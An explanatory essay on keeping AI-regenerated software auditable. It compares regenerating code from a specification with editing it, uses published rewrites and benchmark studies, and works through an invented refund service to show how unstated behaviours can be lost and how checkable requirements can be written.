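# Keeping AI-generated software auditable when it is regenerated instead of maintained

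## What regeneration means and what ordinary oversight relies on

Regeneration is a way of changing software in which an AI model writes a new implementation from a specification, instead of anyone editing the old one. The specification is a maintained, written statement of what the software must do. The older method is maintenance, in which programmers keep the existing code, sometimes for decades, and change a few lines at a time.

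Organisations developed their methods for controlling software around code that is maintained. A program is auditable if someone who took no part in a change can later establish what changed, why, who approved it and which checks it passed. Developers of maintained code get most of this information as a by-product of the tools they use every day. The same tools still run when code is regenerated, but people can learn much less from their output.

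### How people oversee code that changes a little at a time

In an invented example, an online shop has a refund service with 4,000 lines of code and 40 written requirements. All figures for this service, here and below, are also invented. Version 1 lets customers return digital goods within 30 days, and the shop wants to cut this to 14 days.

A programmer who maintains the service finds the line that contains the 30, changes the number to 14, and saves the result as a commit, which is a stored change with an author, a date and a short message giving the reason. A version control system, most commonly Git, stores the commits. It can also compute a diff between any two versions, which lists the lines to remove from the first and the lines to add to get the second. Here the diff removes one line and adds one.

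A second programmer then reads the diff and either approves it or asks for corrections, a step called code review. A server also runs the tests, small programs that call the refund service with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the reviewer approves and the tests pass, the change goes live.

Version control keeps every earlier commit, so anyone can look up who last changed a line, when, and with what message. (Git's command for this is `git blame`.) The commits, approvals, test results and release logs together form an audit trail. If a customer complains about a refused refund, an investigator can trace the refusal to a line of code, the line to a commit, and the commit to a person who can explain what they intended.

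All of this depends on conditions that programmers rarely state because they nearly always hold under maintenance. Reviewing a diff is enough to review a program only if the two versions differ slightly. The person who approves the change from 30 to 14 doesn't need to read the other 3,999 lines, because other people already approved them. If every line differs, Git still produces a correct diff, but the reviewer has to read the whole program and can't rely on earlier approvals.

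Looking up who changed a line is useful only if a person made the change and can explain it. Even without regeneration, that is no longer always the case. In *I shipped Rust I can't write Rust*, Danjou describes moving a command-line tool from the programming language Python to Rust. Danjou can explain the move, because the tool now starts faster and other programs can reuse a native core. But someone investigating a wrong result usually wants to know why a particular line is the way it is, and a person who can't write the language presumably can't explain that.

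Less obviously, tests also depend on the age of the code. Few test suites cover everything a program does. Teams accept the gaps partly because most of the code has already run in production, with real customers and real data, so its worst faults have had time to appear. After the edit to the refund service, only one line is new to production. Age doesn't prove that code is correct, but it is evidence the team gets without extra work, and a new implementation doesn't have it yet.

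### Three ways of using a specification

Writing a specification before the code is an old habit, and teams that now do it for AI models mean quite different things by it. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, looked at three tools that carry the label "spec-driven" and sorted the practice into levels:

- Spec-first: someone writes a specification for the task at hand, the model writes code from it, and after that the specification has done its job.
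- Spec-anchored: the team keeps the specification after the task and goes on using it when the feature changes.
- Spec-as-source: the specification is the main source file, people edit only that, and no person touches the code.

In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) uses the same levels and is more definite about what keeps code and specification consistent at each. At the spec-first level nothing does, and the code soon becomes the only reliable account of what the program does. At the spec-anchored level, the team derives tests from the specification, so that a test fails when the two diverge. Piskala recommends this level for most production systems. At the spec-as-source level, Piskala argues, the two can't diverge because every change to the code comes from the specification.

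That last argument holds only if the generator is trustworthy. The generator is everything that turns a specification into code, including the model, its prompts, tools and settings. Fields where spec-as-source is already routine have trustworthy generators. Piskala's examples include car makers, whose engineers draw control algorithms in the modelling program Simulink, test them by simulation, and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. Web developers similarly generate the outer shell of a service from a description in the OpenAPI format. Both generators are conventional programs that translate a formal notation by fixed rules. A language model works from ordinary prose and has to fill in what the prose leaves open, and Böckeler saw the code vary when generating it several times from the same specification. So "aligned by construction" fairly describes the Simulink case, but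 for now it is more of a hope for the refund service.

The tool maker Tessl has explored this third level for general software. In the version Böckeler tried, each generated file began with a do-not-edit comment, and each specification corresponded to a single code file.

Spec-as-source determines who may edit what, but not how much of the old code remains after a change. In anchored regeneration, a team gives the generator the old code and the change in the specification, and asks for a targeted update. When this succeeds, the diff stays small and most of the ordinary oversight still works. The generator can also start from the specification alone, in which case the new code might share nothing with the old code. The problems described below come mostly from this second approach.

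### Why rewriting became cheap

For decades the standard advice was never to rewrite a working program. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, cites an April 2000 essay in which the programmer Joel Spolsky called doing so "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". Rewrites usually went wrong by running late. In the typical case Gergely describes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a team estimates nine months, but the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must also include, and the team finishes after eighteen months if it's lucky. When Twitter rebuilt its website from scratch in 2019, its engineers wrote that such migrations are "risky and difficult to pitch".

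Models now write most of the code at the companies furthest along in using them. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the share was over 90%, Montoro (2026) reports from the company's stock-market prospectus in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Montoro also notes that Anthropic does not define what counts as a contribution, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, though the increase is hard to doubt.

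Whole-system rewrites have followed. The best documented is that of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, Bun's creator, moved it from the language Zig to Rust with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. GitHub also rewrote the runtime of Copilot, its coding assistant, in Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that the result was 800,000 lines of production code and says a rewrite of that size was unaffordable before agents. The terminal interface of the command-line version is still in the old language, TypeScript (GitHub, 2026). The remaining rows in the table below, and the time and cost of the Copilot rewrite, come from Engineer's Codex.

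| Software | What the company changed | Time | Reported cost of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig, to Rust | 11 days | about $165,000 |
| GitHub Copilot runtime | TypeScript to Rust | about 3.5 months | about $120,000 |
| X web app | new version from scratch | under 6 months | – |
| Shopify's Shop app | rebuilt by a core team of six | 12 weeks | – |
| Discord | desktop and mobile apps, to new frameworks with shared logic in Rust | under way | – |

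Both of the costed projects come to roughly 15 cents per line of new code, not counting people's time. Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers one year. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that did the work, and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies had reasons to publish a success. Gergely adds conditions that many companies won't meet, chiefly an engineer who knows the old code very well and a very strong test suite. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be small compared with the cost of doing the work by hand.

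The Bun rewrite also produced an audit trail faster than anyone was reading it. The final diff added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need 35 days to read it, about three times as long as the models took to write it. Bun's version control system holds 6,502 commits from the port, excluding merges, and the models made 695 of them in the busiest hour. An auditor can inspect every commit, and together they may be an excellent record of what happened. To check the code, Sumner relied on the existing tests and on further copies of Claude as reviewers, and also personally read a good part of it.

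### Rewriting once and rewriting at every change

None of the projects in the table is regeneration as defined above. They are one-off rewrites, and for oversight the difference is large.

In a one-off rewrite, the old program is still there to copy. Engineer's Codex points out that it serves as the specification, which is why the task suits agents so well. Sumner's instructions were to port file by file, so that the Rust would look like a translation of the Zig and programmers who knew the old code would recognise the new. Afterwards the team went back to maintenance, fixing bugs in the Rust code, tidying it gradually and reviewing changes to it. The audit trail has one break, at a known date, and the team could take exceptional care over it.

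Fowler's *Regenerative Software* instead proposes systems in which replacement is "normal, not exceptional" and people trust evaluation rather than authorship. In these systems, the break comes with every change. If the shop alters its refund rules once a week and the generator starts afresh each time, no line of the service is ever more than a week old, and blame traces every line to last week's generation. Evidence from long use in production never builds up for the code, though it can for the specification and the tests, which is more or less Fowler's bet. Care once reserved for exceptional replacements is also needed every week, so someone has to decide how much of it should be routine.

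The large rewrites are good evidence that replacing a program is now affordable, but much weaker evidence that a team can do it repeatedly and keep control, because each company in the published accounts has done it only once.

### Hyrum's law

Suppose the specification is good and the new version satisfies all of it. Users may still find that something has broken, and the reason has a name. Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behavior that they can observe, whatever its makers promised. (An interface, or API, is the set of calls through which other programs use a piece of software.)

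*Software Engineering at Google* illustrates this with a program that puts five words, including "apple" and "banana", into a hash table, a common kind of container, and prints them in an arbitrary order. Most programmers know that the order isn't guaranteed. But it may stay the same for years, and meanwhile someone writes a program that needs the third word to be "apple", often without noticing the dependence. If the hash table is inside a service that sends its contents to other programs, those may come to depend on the order too, even though the people who wrote them have never heard of the hash table. Some languages now shuffle the order on purpose to stop people relying on it, but according to the book, some code now relies on the shuffling as an inefficient way to get random numbers.

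In *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, eaftan observes that clients will depend on an implementation detail even when the documentation tells them not to, which is why migrations that look simple turn out to be hard. Configurations and documents that a model rewrites in full raise the same difficulty, although most of the evidence concerns code. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, treats backward compatibility as a force in all kinds of systems.

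Hyrum's law is only a nuisance for maintained software, because an edit to one line changes few behaviors and leaves the rest as they were, including those nobody thought about. In a full rewrite, each unstated behavior survives only if the generator happens to reproduce it.

Bun's port from Zig to Rust provides real examples. When the old code read text stored in two-byte units, it ignored a single byte left over at the end. The Rust replacement crashed the program on the same input, so the team changed it to ignore the byte again. Elsewhere, the Zig code made a necessary call inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig ran that call in every build. The Rust line looks almost identical, but Rust removes assertions of that kind, including any calls inside them, from the version that goes to users. The fault therefore appeared only in that version and not in developers'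 own builds. Sumner counts 19 known regressions of this and other sorts, all since fixed, against 128 bugs in the previous release that the new one fixes. On those figures the rewrite was well worth it, but the 19 regressions got through even though the models had the old code and two reviewing agents checked every line.

### The refund service, regenerated

Now suppose the shop changes its refund window by regeneration. Someone edits one of the 40 requirements, changing 30 days to 14, so the specification diff is a single line and easy to read. The generator receives all 40 requirements and writes version 2 from scratch. The code diff has about 4,000 lines removed and about 4,000 added.

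Version 1 had a behavior that no requirement or test covers. When a customer asks for a refund and the connection drops before the answer arrives, the customer's app sends the same request again. Version 1 kept a list of the requests it had already paid, and when one came in a second time, it returned the earlier answer without paying again. A programmer may have added this years ago after something went wrong, and explained it in the commit message.

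Version 2 pays every valid request it receives. It passes all the tests because the team derived them from the 40 requirements, none of which mentions repeated requests. The customer's app still retries after a dropped connection, so it now sometimes collects a refund twice. The app depended on a behavior that the refund service had never promised, which is an example of Hyrum's law.

In principle, the reviewer could have caught this, because the diff shows the lines that kept the list of paid requests as removed. But it also shows every other line of version 1 as removed, and nearly all of those removals are harmless because version 2 does the same work with different code. The reviewer would have to notice that one removal among some 4,000 has no counterpart in the added lines. Under maintenance, deleting the check would have produced a diff of a few lines, and almost any reviewer would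 have asked about it.

It's also quite possible that the generator would add the protection without any instruction, because refusing to pay twice is common practice in payment software. That would help, but it would make the audit harder in one way, because whether the shop pays twice would then depend on which run of the generator it deployed. Version 3, which the team might generate the following week for an unrelated reason, could lose the protection again without any change in the requirements to explain it.

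## Choosing which parts to regenerate and which to edit

A team can decide separately how to handle each component of a system, meaning any part it can replace without rewriting the others. It has three options for each one.

In ordinary editing, a person or an agent (a model that can read files, run programs and change code) patches the existing code. In full regeneration, the generator works from the specification alone. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) writes this as A₀ = G(S₀) and A₁ = G(S₁), where G is the generator, S₀ and S₁ are the old and new specifications, and A₀ and A₁ are the resulting programs. Anchored regeneration also gives the generator the old program, so in the same notation it would be A₁ = G(A₀, S₀ → S₁).

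Anchored regeneration can look just like an agent editing code, but the specification changes first, so every code change should have a requirement behind it. Tërnava (2026), in *Where Did the Variability Go?*, proposes it for larger programs, where a full rewrite would disturb unrelated code, but did not try it because the demonstration programs were too small to need it. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a model finds the parts of a structured specification that a request affects, people review the specification change, and the model then updates the matching code. The paper still predicts some drift between specification and code over many updates, and suggests occasionally deriving a fresh specification from the code to measure it.

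An update meant to be targeted can also change code it didn't need to. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks from open-source projects. On average, 11% of the code in a patch was unneeded, and 89% of that unneeded code changed what the program does. Developers' own patches contained slightly more unneeded code, about 14%. Reviewers therefore still have to read the diff of a targeted update, as they would for a colleague's edit.

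### Fowler's case for replaceable code

Chad Fowler, former chief technology officer of the company behind the app Wunderlist, argues in *Immutable Infrastructure, Immutable Code* that editing code does the same damage as adjusting running servers by hand. Operators used to log in to servers and adjust them until nobody could say what state a server was in. Many then began replacing servers instead of repairing them, a practice called immutable infrastructure. In Fowler's account, a programmer who edits code assumes that they understand the whole program and that the change is local. After enough edits, anyone who wants to know why the code is the way it is has to retrace the changes that produced it, which Fowler calls "archaeology instead of engineering". Agents speed this up because they can edit code much faster than people can follow the changes.

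According to Fowler, a component that nobody can regenerate from its specification and evaluation suite is "not well-defined enough to exist". To apply the deletion test, a team imagines deleting the code and generating it again, then asks what it would use to decide whether the new version was correct. If the answer is the old code, Fowler argues in *The Deletion Test*, then that code has become the specification, the test suite and the bug database, and regeneration would be reckless. If the tests and written rules are enough to tell a correct version from an incorrect one, regeneration is the conservative choice.

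Some things must stay fixed when code is regenerated. Suppose two teams' services exchange messages in a shared format. Either team can regenerate its own service, even in a different language, but neither can change the format alone. Fowler, in *The Phoenix Primitives* (2026), calls such shared boundaries the conservation layer and considers them more important to the design than any code behind them. Each team also keeps its specification, evaluations and provenance record.

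Fowler has some experience with this from Wunderlist, where programmers could use any language, provided the program stayed small enough to rewrite easily if it failed. Tessl's *Stop Maintaining Your Code. Start Replacing It* (2026), an interview, credits Fowler with replacing 70% of a codebase in three months and cutting costs by 75%. Tessl has a stake in this way of working, and the figures don't show whether the replacement lost anything.

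### The trust that old code has earned

The classic objection to rewriting comes from Spolsky's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000). The browser maker Netscape had gone almost three years without a major release because it was rewriting its code from scratch. Spolsky imagines a two-page function that only displays a window. The extra lines that make it look far too long are bug fixes. One handles computers without Internet Explorer, another handles computers that run low on memory, and a third handles a user who pulls out the floppy disk halfway through. Each bug took weeks of real use to find, and a rewrite discards the fixes.

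Spolsky also objected that a rewrite gave competitors a lead of two or three years. That objection is much weaker now that models can port a program like Bun in days. His point about bug fixes still holds, because making code easier to produce doesn't help anyone remember why a line is there. But Spolsky was arguing against rewriting whole programs, and didn't object to replacing a recently written function in experimental code.

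In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Oren Eini, who blogs as Ayende, objects to letting agents rewrite code that people have already checked. He describes a developer who spends a week with an agent, correcting and reviewing its code until it is right. Six months later someone wants a change in the same area, and the agent rewrites everything. Even if a model wrote the old code, people had since reviewed it, tested it and run it under real load, and they have done none of that with the new code. So the rewrite is not "an equivalent exchange", and the team has to do the checking again. Eini doesn't accept that a good specification would solve this, because programmers already use code to state unambiguously what a system should do.

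Regeneration suits many components whose specification is much shorter than their code. "Never pay the same request twice" is one sentence, but the code that enforces it may take fifty lines and could take many forms. Something like Spolsky's window function is better edited, because most of its value is in the special cases and a complete specification might be nearly as long as the code.

Fowler has moved somewhat closer to the objectors' view. *Immutable Infrastructure, Immutable Code* dismisses knowledge that exists only in the implementation: "it's not knowledge. It's risk." By June 2026, Fowler was warning in *The Implementation Remembers* that models clean up strange-looking code, such as a timeout of exactly 17 seconds whose reason everyone has forgotten. Fowler said teams should find out what lessons the old code holds before they replace it. Both sides now agree that the old code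 holds lessons, but Fowler would write them into the specification and replace the code, while Spolsky and Ayende would leave working code alone.

The deletion test also misses gaps that nobody has noticed, because imagining the deletion only brings out the ones people are nervous about. The refund service's team had 40 requirements and a test suite derived from them, so it could have passed the deletion test in good faith before losing the protection against double payment.

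### What happens when agents keep editing

Replacing code looks better than editing it if edited code decays quickly. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this decay by having agents extend their own programs. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its own previous code, with no memory of having written it. It never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a code search tool that handles only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java as well, so an agent that builds in assumptions about Python has to undo them later. The current version of the benchmark has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, up from 20 problems and 93 checkpoints in an earlier version that Orlanski describes in *agent copy pasta*.

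Orlanski and colleagues scored two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity has piled up in overgrown functions. To calculate it, they gave each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through a function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

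Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion also rose in 53% of 473 ordinary Python projects over their histories, at about a fifth of the speed per step, though steps in the benchmark and steps between commits differ in size. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end. Agents told to avoid sloppy code started with cleaner code, but the instructions mostly didn't slow its decline. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints. It also had the least erosion, so code from newer models may well decay more slowly.

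These results support Fowler's complaint about editing, but they don't show that Fowler's remedy works, because no agent in the main experiments throws its code away and starts again from the complete specification. A fresh version would presumably have some of the added complexity too, since the programs have more to do by the end.

The main problem with editing may be that later changes fail more often, rather than that the code becomes untidy. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier changes. Over 1,996 pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. When all earlier tests also had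 to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

The cause was mostly code that was already broken. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code failed earlier tests, and in only 1.9% of those did everything pass after the next change. When the starting code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers' (2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1). This comparison excludes the few tasks that the starting code had already solved by accident.

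This suggests rejecting any edit that breaks an earlier test, which would take much less effort than replacement. The agents in the experiment couldn't do this themselves because they never saw those tests. But no program had gone through more than two earlier agent changes, and the typical developer patch changed 17 lines, so the experiment could easily have missed the kind of slow decay seen in SlopCodeBench.

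Other results are mixed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that agents usually do worse, by up to 13.1%, when building on agents' code than on people's, although GPT-5 did slightly better on two benchmarks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 proposed changes to real projects and follows the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures of quality and upkeep, the five agents differed more from one another than from people. A team would be wise to track the quality of its own agent's edits over time instead of relying on an average across agents.

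### What happens when models write afresh

Direct comparisons of editing and rewriting are scarce, and the clearest one uses very small models. In *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, Andrejev (2026) trained two models to change Dart code for Flutter, an app framework. One version of each model rewrites the whole file, and the other makes a series of search-and-replace edits. Andrejev checked their output on about 1,790 tasks with Dart's static analysis, which looks for errors without running the program.

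| Model | Whole file passes | Edits pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow-Pony, 100 million parameters | 80.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 500 million parameters | 90.0% | 50.1% |

Most of the failed edit runs had finished normally. A common fault was that the search text matched several places in the file and the software changed the first one. Edited versions came closest to the quality of whole-file versions on short, local changes. A judging model rated the edited version higher in roughly 10–18% of runs with six edits or fewer, and in almost none of the longest runs.

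This doesn't show that the refund service needs a rewrite. Production agents use far larger models and can run the compiler and the tests between edits, which Andrejev's models could not. Static analysis also can't detect when a rewritten file has lost a behavior, which is the main danger with regeneration. And because both versions of each model saw the old file, the experiment compares two ways of doing something like anchored regeneration and doesn't test replacing existing code without seeing it.

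Tërnava had a model write a product line, a family of related programs with different selections of features, from the specification alone. Developers normally build such a family from shared code with switches that turn features on or off. Tërnava instead described three variants of `wc`, the Unix command that counts lines and words, in one specification file, and Claude Opus 4 wrote a separate program for each. To add a feature to one variant, Tërnava made a single edit to the specification and regenerated only that variant.

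The drawback is that two variants with the same feature may implement it differently, so a bug fix in one variant's code doesn't carry over to the others. They may not have that bug, or they may have a different one in the same place, so someone has to check each. If the mistake was in the specification, correcting it there can fix every variant, but only after the team regenerates them all. `wc` is also among the easiest tests of regeneration, because the standard version has roughly 800 lines and keeps no data between runs.

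Requirements that arrive piecemeal are another reason to start afresh. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models that got their instructions in pieces did 39% worse on average than models that got them all at once. The proposed explanation is that a model commits to an early interpretation and keeps building on it. The experiment didn't test coding agents that use tools, so the 39% doesn't show how large the effect is in software. When discussion has overturned the original plan, it is still sensible to write the settled decisions into one coherent specification and restart from that.

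### Criteria for each component

None of these experiments tests all three options on the same components over many changes, so any rule for choosing relies partly on judgement. Five properties of the component matter most.

**Size.** Fowler, in *The Regenerative Grain* (2026), suggests that a person or a model should be able to understand a component's rules and edge cases in about ten minutes. Full regeneration has worked at that scale. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), Monperrus had Claude Code build a small coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same text. With larger programs, even a perfect account of behavior may not be enough. In *Skeleton Coding* (2026), an agent that could look up the correct output for any input still fell short, so the paper recommends also specifying some of the program's structure.

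**Completeness of tests.** The team should ask which behaviors could disappear without any test failing. Incomplete tests are also a problem for editing, as Pan and colleagues found, but a smaller one than for full regeneration.

**Consequences of an error.** Fowler wants extreme care with cryptography, protocol parsers, speed-critical code, and regulated or safety-critical components. Code that moves money probably belongs on the list too, because the shop may never recover a mistaken payment.

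A component that stores no data is much easier to replace. If it stores data, Fowler's condition for replacing it is that no other part of the system may change that data. Otherwise, other programs that write to the data may depend on how the old code handled it.

**Number of dependents.** Teams tend to discover late how much code depends on the part they are changing. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a change to a 717,000-line codebase. The agent's first specification listed 110 affected files, and the list grew to 160 over fourteen rounds of checking it against the code. Pete Hodgson, quoted in Mason's *The Code You're Not Reading*, considers rewriting fine for throwaway tools and for programs with a clean external interface.

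A team can repair a tangled structure without replacing the component, so it is not on the list. Mason had an agent convert a Perl script into about 4,000 lines of Python, half of which ended up in one file. After several prompts, the agent reorganised the code around a missing concept, and the program stayed in use.

The refund service does badly on all five, using the same invented details as before:

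| Criterion | Full regeneration is reasonable if | Refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Size | someone can understand it in about ten minutes | 4,000 lines and 40 requirements |
| Completeness of tests | losing any behavior that matters makes a test fail | no test sends the same request twice |
| Cost of an error | the team can undo mistakes cheaply | it pays out money |
| Stored data | it keeps none, or only it can change what it keeps | it keeps the list of requests already paid |
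| Dependents | they are few and known, and use a fixed interface | the customer's app relies on an unstated behavior |

So the shop should not regenerate the whole service to change 30 days to 14. Anchored regeneration suits this change well, because the reviewer can trace the edited line to the edited requirement and has only a small diff to read. An ordinary edit would be just as safe today, but someone would also have to update the requirement, or the next full regeneration would bring back the 30 days.

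The answer changes if the shop splits up the service. Suppose 300 of the 4,000 lines only determine whether a purchase qualifies for a refund, given the type of goods and the number of days since the sale. This part stores nothing, and only the rest of the service calls it. With five types of goods and a limit of 60 days, the team can test every combination in about 300 cases, so it could regenerate these lines in full each time the rules change. For the code that pays customers and keeps the list of paid requests, the team should still use editing or anchored regeneration. Writing down the rule about repeated requests as requirement 41, with a test, would close the known gap, but this code would still move money and keep data.

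If the customer's app needs to show the last day for a refund, it is safer to get the date from the service than to generate a second copy of the rules from the same specification, even though generating one would be easy. With two copies, a bug fixed in one would stay in the other, as with the `wc` variants, and the app might promise a refund that the service refuses.

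## Writing a specification that can be audited

Full and anchored regeneration both begin with a change to the specification, so an auditor will look there first to learn what the software should do. If the requirements for maintained code are vague, an auditor can consult the code, the commit messages and the people who wrote them. If a generator replaces the code every few weeks, the specification has to supply most of that information.

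### The parts of a specification

In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi divides a specification S into five parts, S = (R, C, I, T, O): requirements, contracts and invariants, interfaces and schemas, tests, and operational objectives such as speed. The paper includes a complete specification for a program that prices orders, which is a good model for the refund service. (The refund details below are invented, as before.)

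| Part | Order pricing | Refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | apply sales tax after the discount, and round halves to the nearest even number | refuse refunds for digital goods after 14 days |
| Contracts and invariants | subtotal − discount + tax = total, exactly | refunds for a purchase never add up to more than its price |
| Interfaces and schemas | orders arrive in JSON, a common text format, with prices in whole cents | each request has a purchase number, an amount and a request ID |
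| Tests | orders on each boundary between discount tiers, with totals worked out by hand | one request on day 14 and one on day 15 |
| Operational objectives | 99% of orders take less than a millisecond | 99% of answers arrive before the app stops waiting |

A requirement usually covers one situation, while an invariant has to hold in all of them, including those nobody thought of. No requirement for the refund service mentioned repeated requests, but version 2 would have broken the invariant in the table by paying a full refund twice. A test program can search for such failures by sending thousands of random requests, some repeated, and checking the invariant after each one. This check would miss a customer who asks for a fifth of the price back and gets it twice, because two fifths is still less than the price. The shop therefore also needs an explicit rule on repeated requests.

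The pricing specification also contains two tables, one of discount tiers and one of tax rates (such as 7.25% for California), that have no letter in Di Santi's scheme. A generator can't work these out from the requirements, so someone has to supply them. The refund service also depends on a fact like this: the customer's app repeats a request when the connection drops. Reasons belong in the specification too, because the commit messages that used to record them are discarded with the old code. If someone had written down why Fowler's timeout was exactly 17 seconds, a model would be less likely to change or remove it.

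Di Santi is careful about what a program proves by passing its checks. Requirements, contracts and interfaces are obligations that the program A must satisfy, written A ⊨ (R, C, I). Tests give only partial evidence that it does, and the objectives need measurement. The claim that an auditor can actually check is

V(A, S) = PASS

where V is a named validation procedure that anyone can run again. A pass is worth little if V is weak. Di Santi counts weak validation as specification debt, along with outdated assumptions and contracts that contradict what people intended.

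### From a vague requirement to a checkable one

"Customers can return digital goods within 14 days" looks clear, but two careful programmers could implement it differently. Do the 14 days run from payment or from download? Does day 14 still count, and in which time zone does it end? What about goods that customers bought while the window was 30 days? The old code already contained answers to most of these questions, so a programmer could change 30 to 14 without thinking about them. A generator that starts afresh has to choose again each time. A checkable version might read:

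> Requirement 12. The date of payment is day 0, and days end at midnight UTC. The service accepts a refund request for digital goods if the request arrives on day 14 or earlier. It refuses later requests with the code WINDOW_CLOSED. For goods paid for before 1 March, the last day is day 30. The 14-day limit exists because publishers reimburse the shop for 14 days only.

An auditor can turn every sentence except the one that gives the reason into a test. The exception for older purchases adds an input to the rules on who qualifies, so that part of the service needs about 600 test cases instead of 300.

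The missing rule on double payment needs similar care:

> Requirement 41. Every refund request has an ID that the app chooses. If a request has the same ID, purchase and amount as an earlier one, the service returns the earlier answer and pays nothing more, even if both arrive at the same moment. If the ID is the same but the purchase or amount differs, the service refuses the request with the code ID_REUSED. The service keeps IDs for 90 days, and a new version of the service keeps using the same list. Reason: the app repeats a request if the connection drops before it gets an answer.

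The words about simultaneous requests are easy to leave out. A program might look up the ID, pay, and only then add the ID to its list. If the second copy arrives between the lookup and the addition, the program pays twice. A test that sends the copies one after the other won't catch this, so the rule needs a second test that sends them together.

Without requirement 41, the protection would depend on whether the generator happened to include it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how models handle such omissions, using 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and performance on them was more likely to drop after a model update.

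However carefully the team writes the specification, the generator will still have to guess in places. Di Santi prompts the generator to state its assumption in a comment wherever the specification is ambiguous. These comments give the auditor a list of gaps to close, but the list includes only the gaps the generator detected.

### Whether more explicit requirements help

Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* with 72 people who had taken courses in requirements engineering. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two small Python programs, either one that suggests meeting times or one that checks whether there are enough resources to meet a set of requests. A third of them started without a specification. A third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.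 The rest used a longer template that also asked for invariants, edge cases, rules for breaking ties, and things the program must never do.

The researchers ran 33 hidden tests on each program. They then gave everyone a new requirement, for example that no meeting may start after 15:00 on a Friday, and counted the submissions in which a previously passing test now failed.

| Specification | Average failures out of 33 | Invariant tests failed | Submissions that regressed after the change |
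|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.54 | 92.7% | 2 of 24 |
| Short template | 19.67 | 85.4% | 2 of 24 |
| Long template | 11.38 | 31.5% | 4 of 24 |

The short template barely helped, while the long one nearly halved the failures. The difference in failures was clear in a direct comparison of the groups, but in an adjusted model it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. Many of the tests check rules that the researchers considered plausible but never told the participants, so the experiment partly measures whether people think of the right rules when a form prompts them to. Someone at the shop likewise has to think of repeated requests before anyone can write requirement 41.

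The long template also affected how much people trusted their programs. Those without a specification overestimated their score on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated theirs by about 22.

It is harder to tell which items in the template helped. Programs whose specification included invariants had 2.6 times the odds of passing a test, and so did those whose specification listed forbidden behavior. Acceptance criteria were associated with more failures, which Onagh and Nayebi suspect is because people wrote them for harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that only the short template, as printed, asks for acceptance criteria, so including them mostly indicates that someone used the weaker template. The good results for invariants may likewise be due to the long template as a whole.

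Eight regressions are too few to show that explicit specifications make later changes riskier, as the last column of the table might suggest. The odds of a regression were 2.22 times as high with the long template as with no specification, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 17.35, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a very large increase. If the templates made no difference, chance would put four or more of the eight regressions in the long-template group about one time in four. Programs in that group also had more passing tests that could break, about 22 on average before the change, against 11 or 12 without a specification. The two groups lost almost the same share of their passing tests, 0.70% and 0.58%.

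Onagh and Nayebi also conclude that the long template made regressions shallower than the short one. Their averages work out to about nine lost tests in one group and four in the other, so a single bad submission could account for the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether explicit requirements protect existing behavior when one of them changes, which is the question that matters most for regeneration.

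Writing a requirement down doesn't guarantee that it reaches the model. On average, people with the long template mentioned only 60% of its contents in their prompts. Regeneration avoids that loss by giving the generator the whole specification, but the generator may still fail to follow parts of it. Böckeler watched an agent describe the existing classes in a codebase, then treat its own notes as a new specification and build the same classes again. Another agent applied a general principle far beyond what the task needed. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a written requirement as evidence of how the program behaves unless a test checks that requirement.

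### A file system generated from specifications

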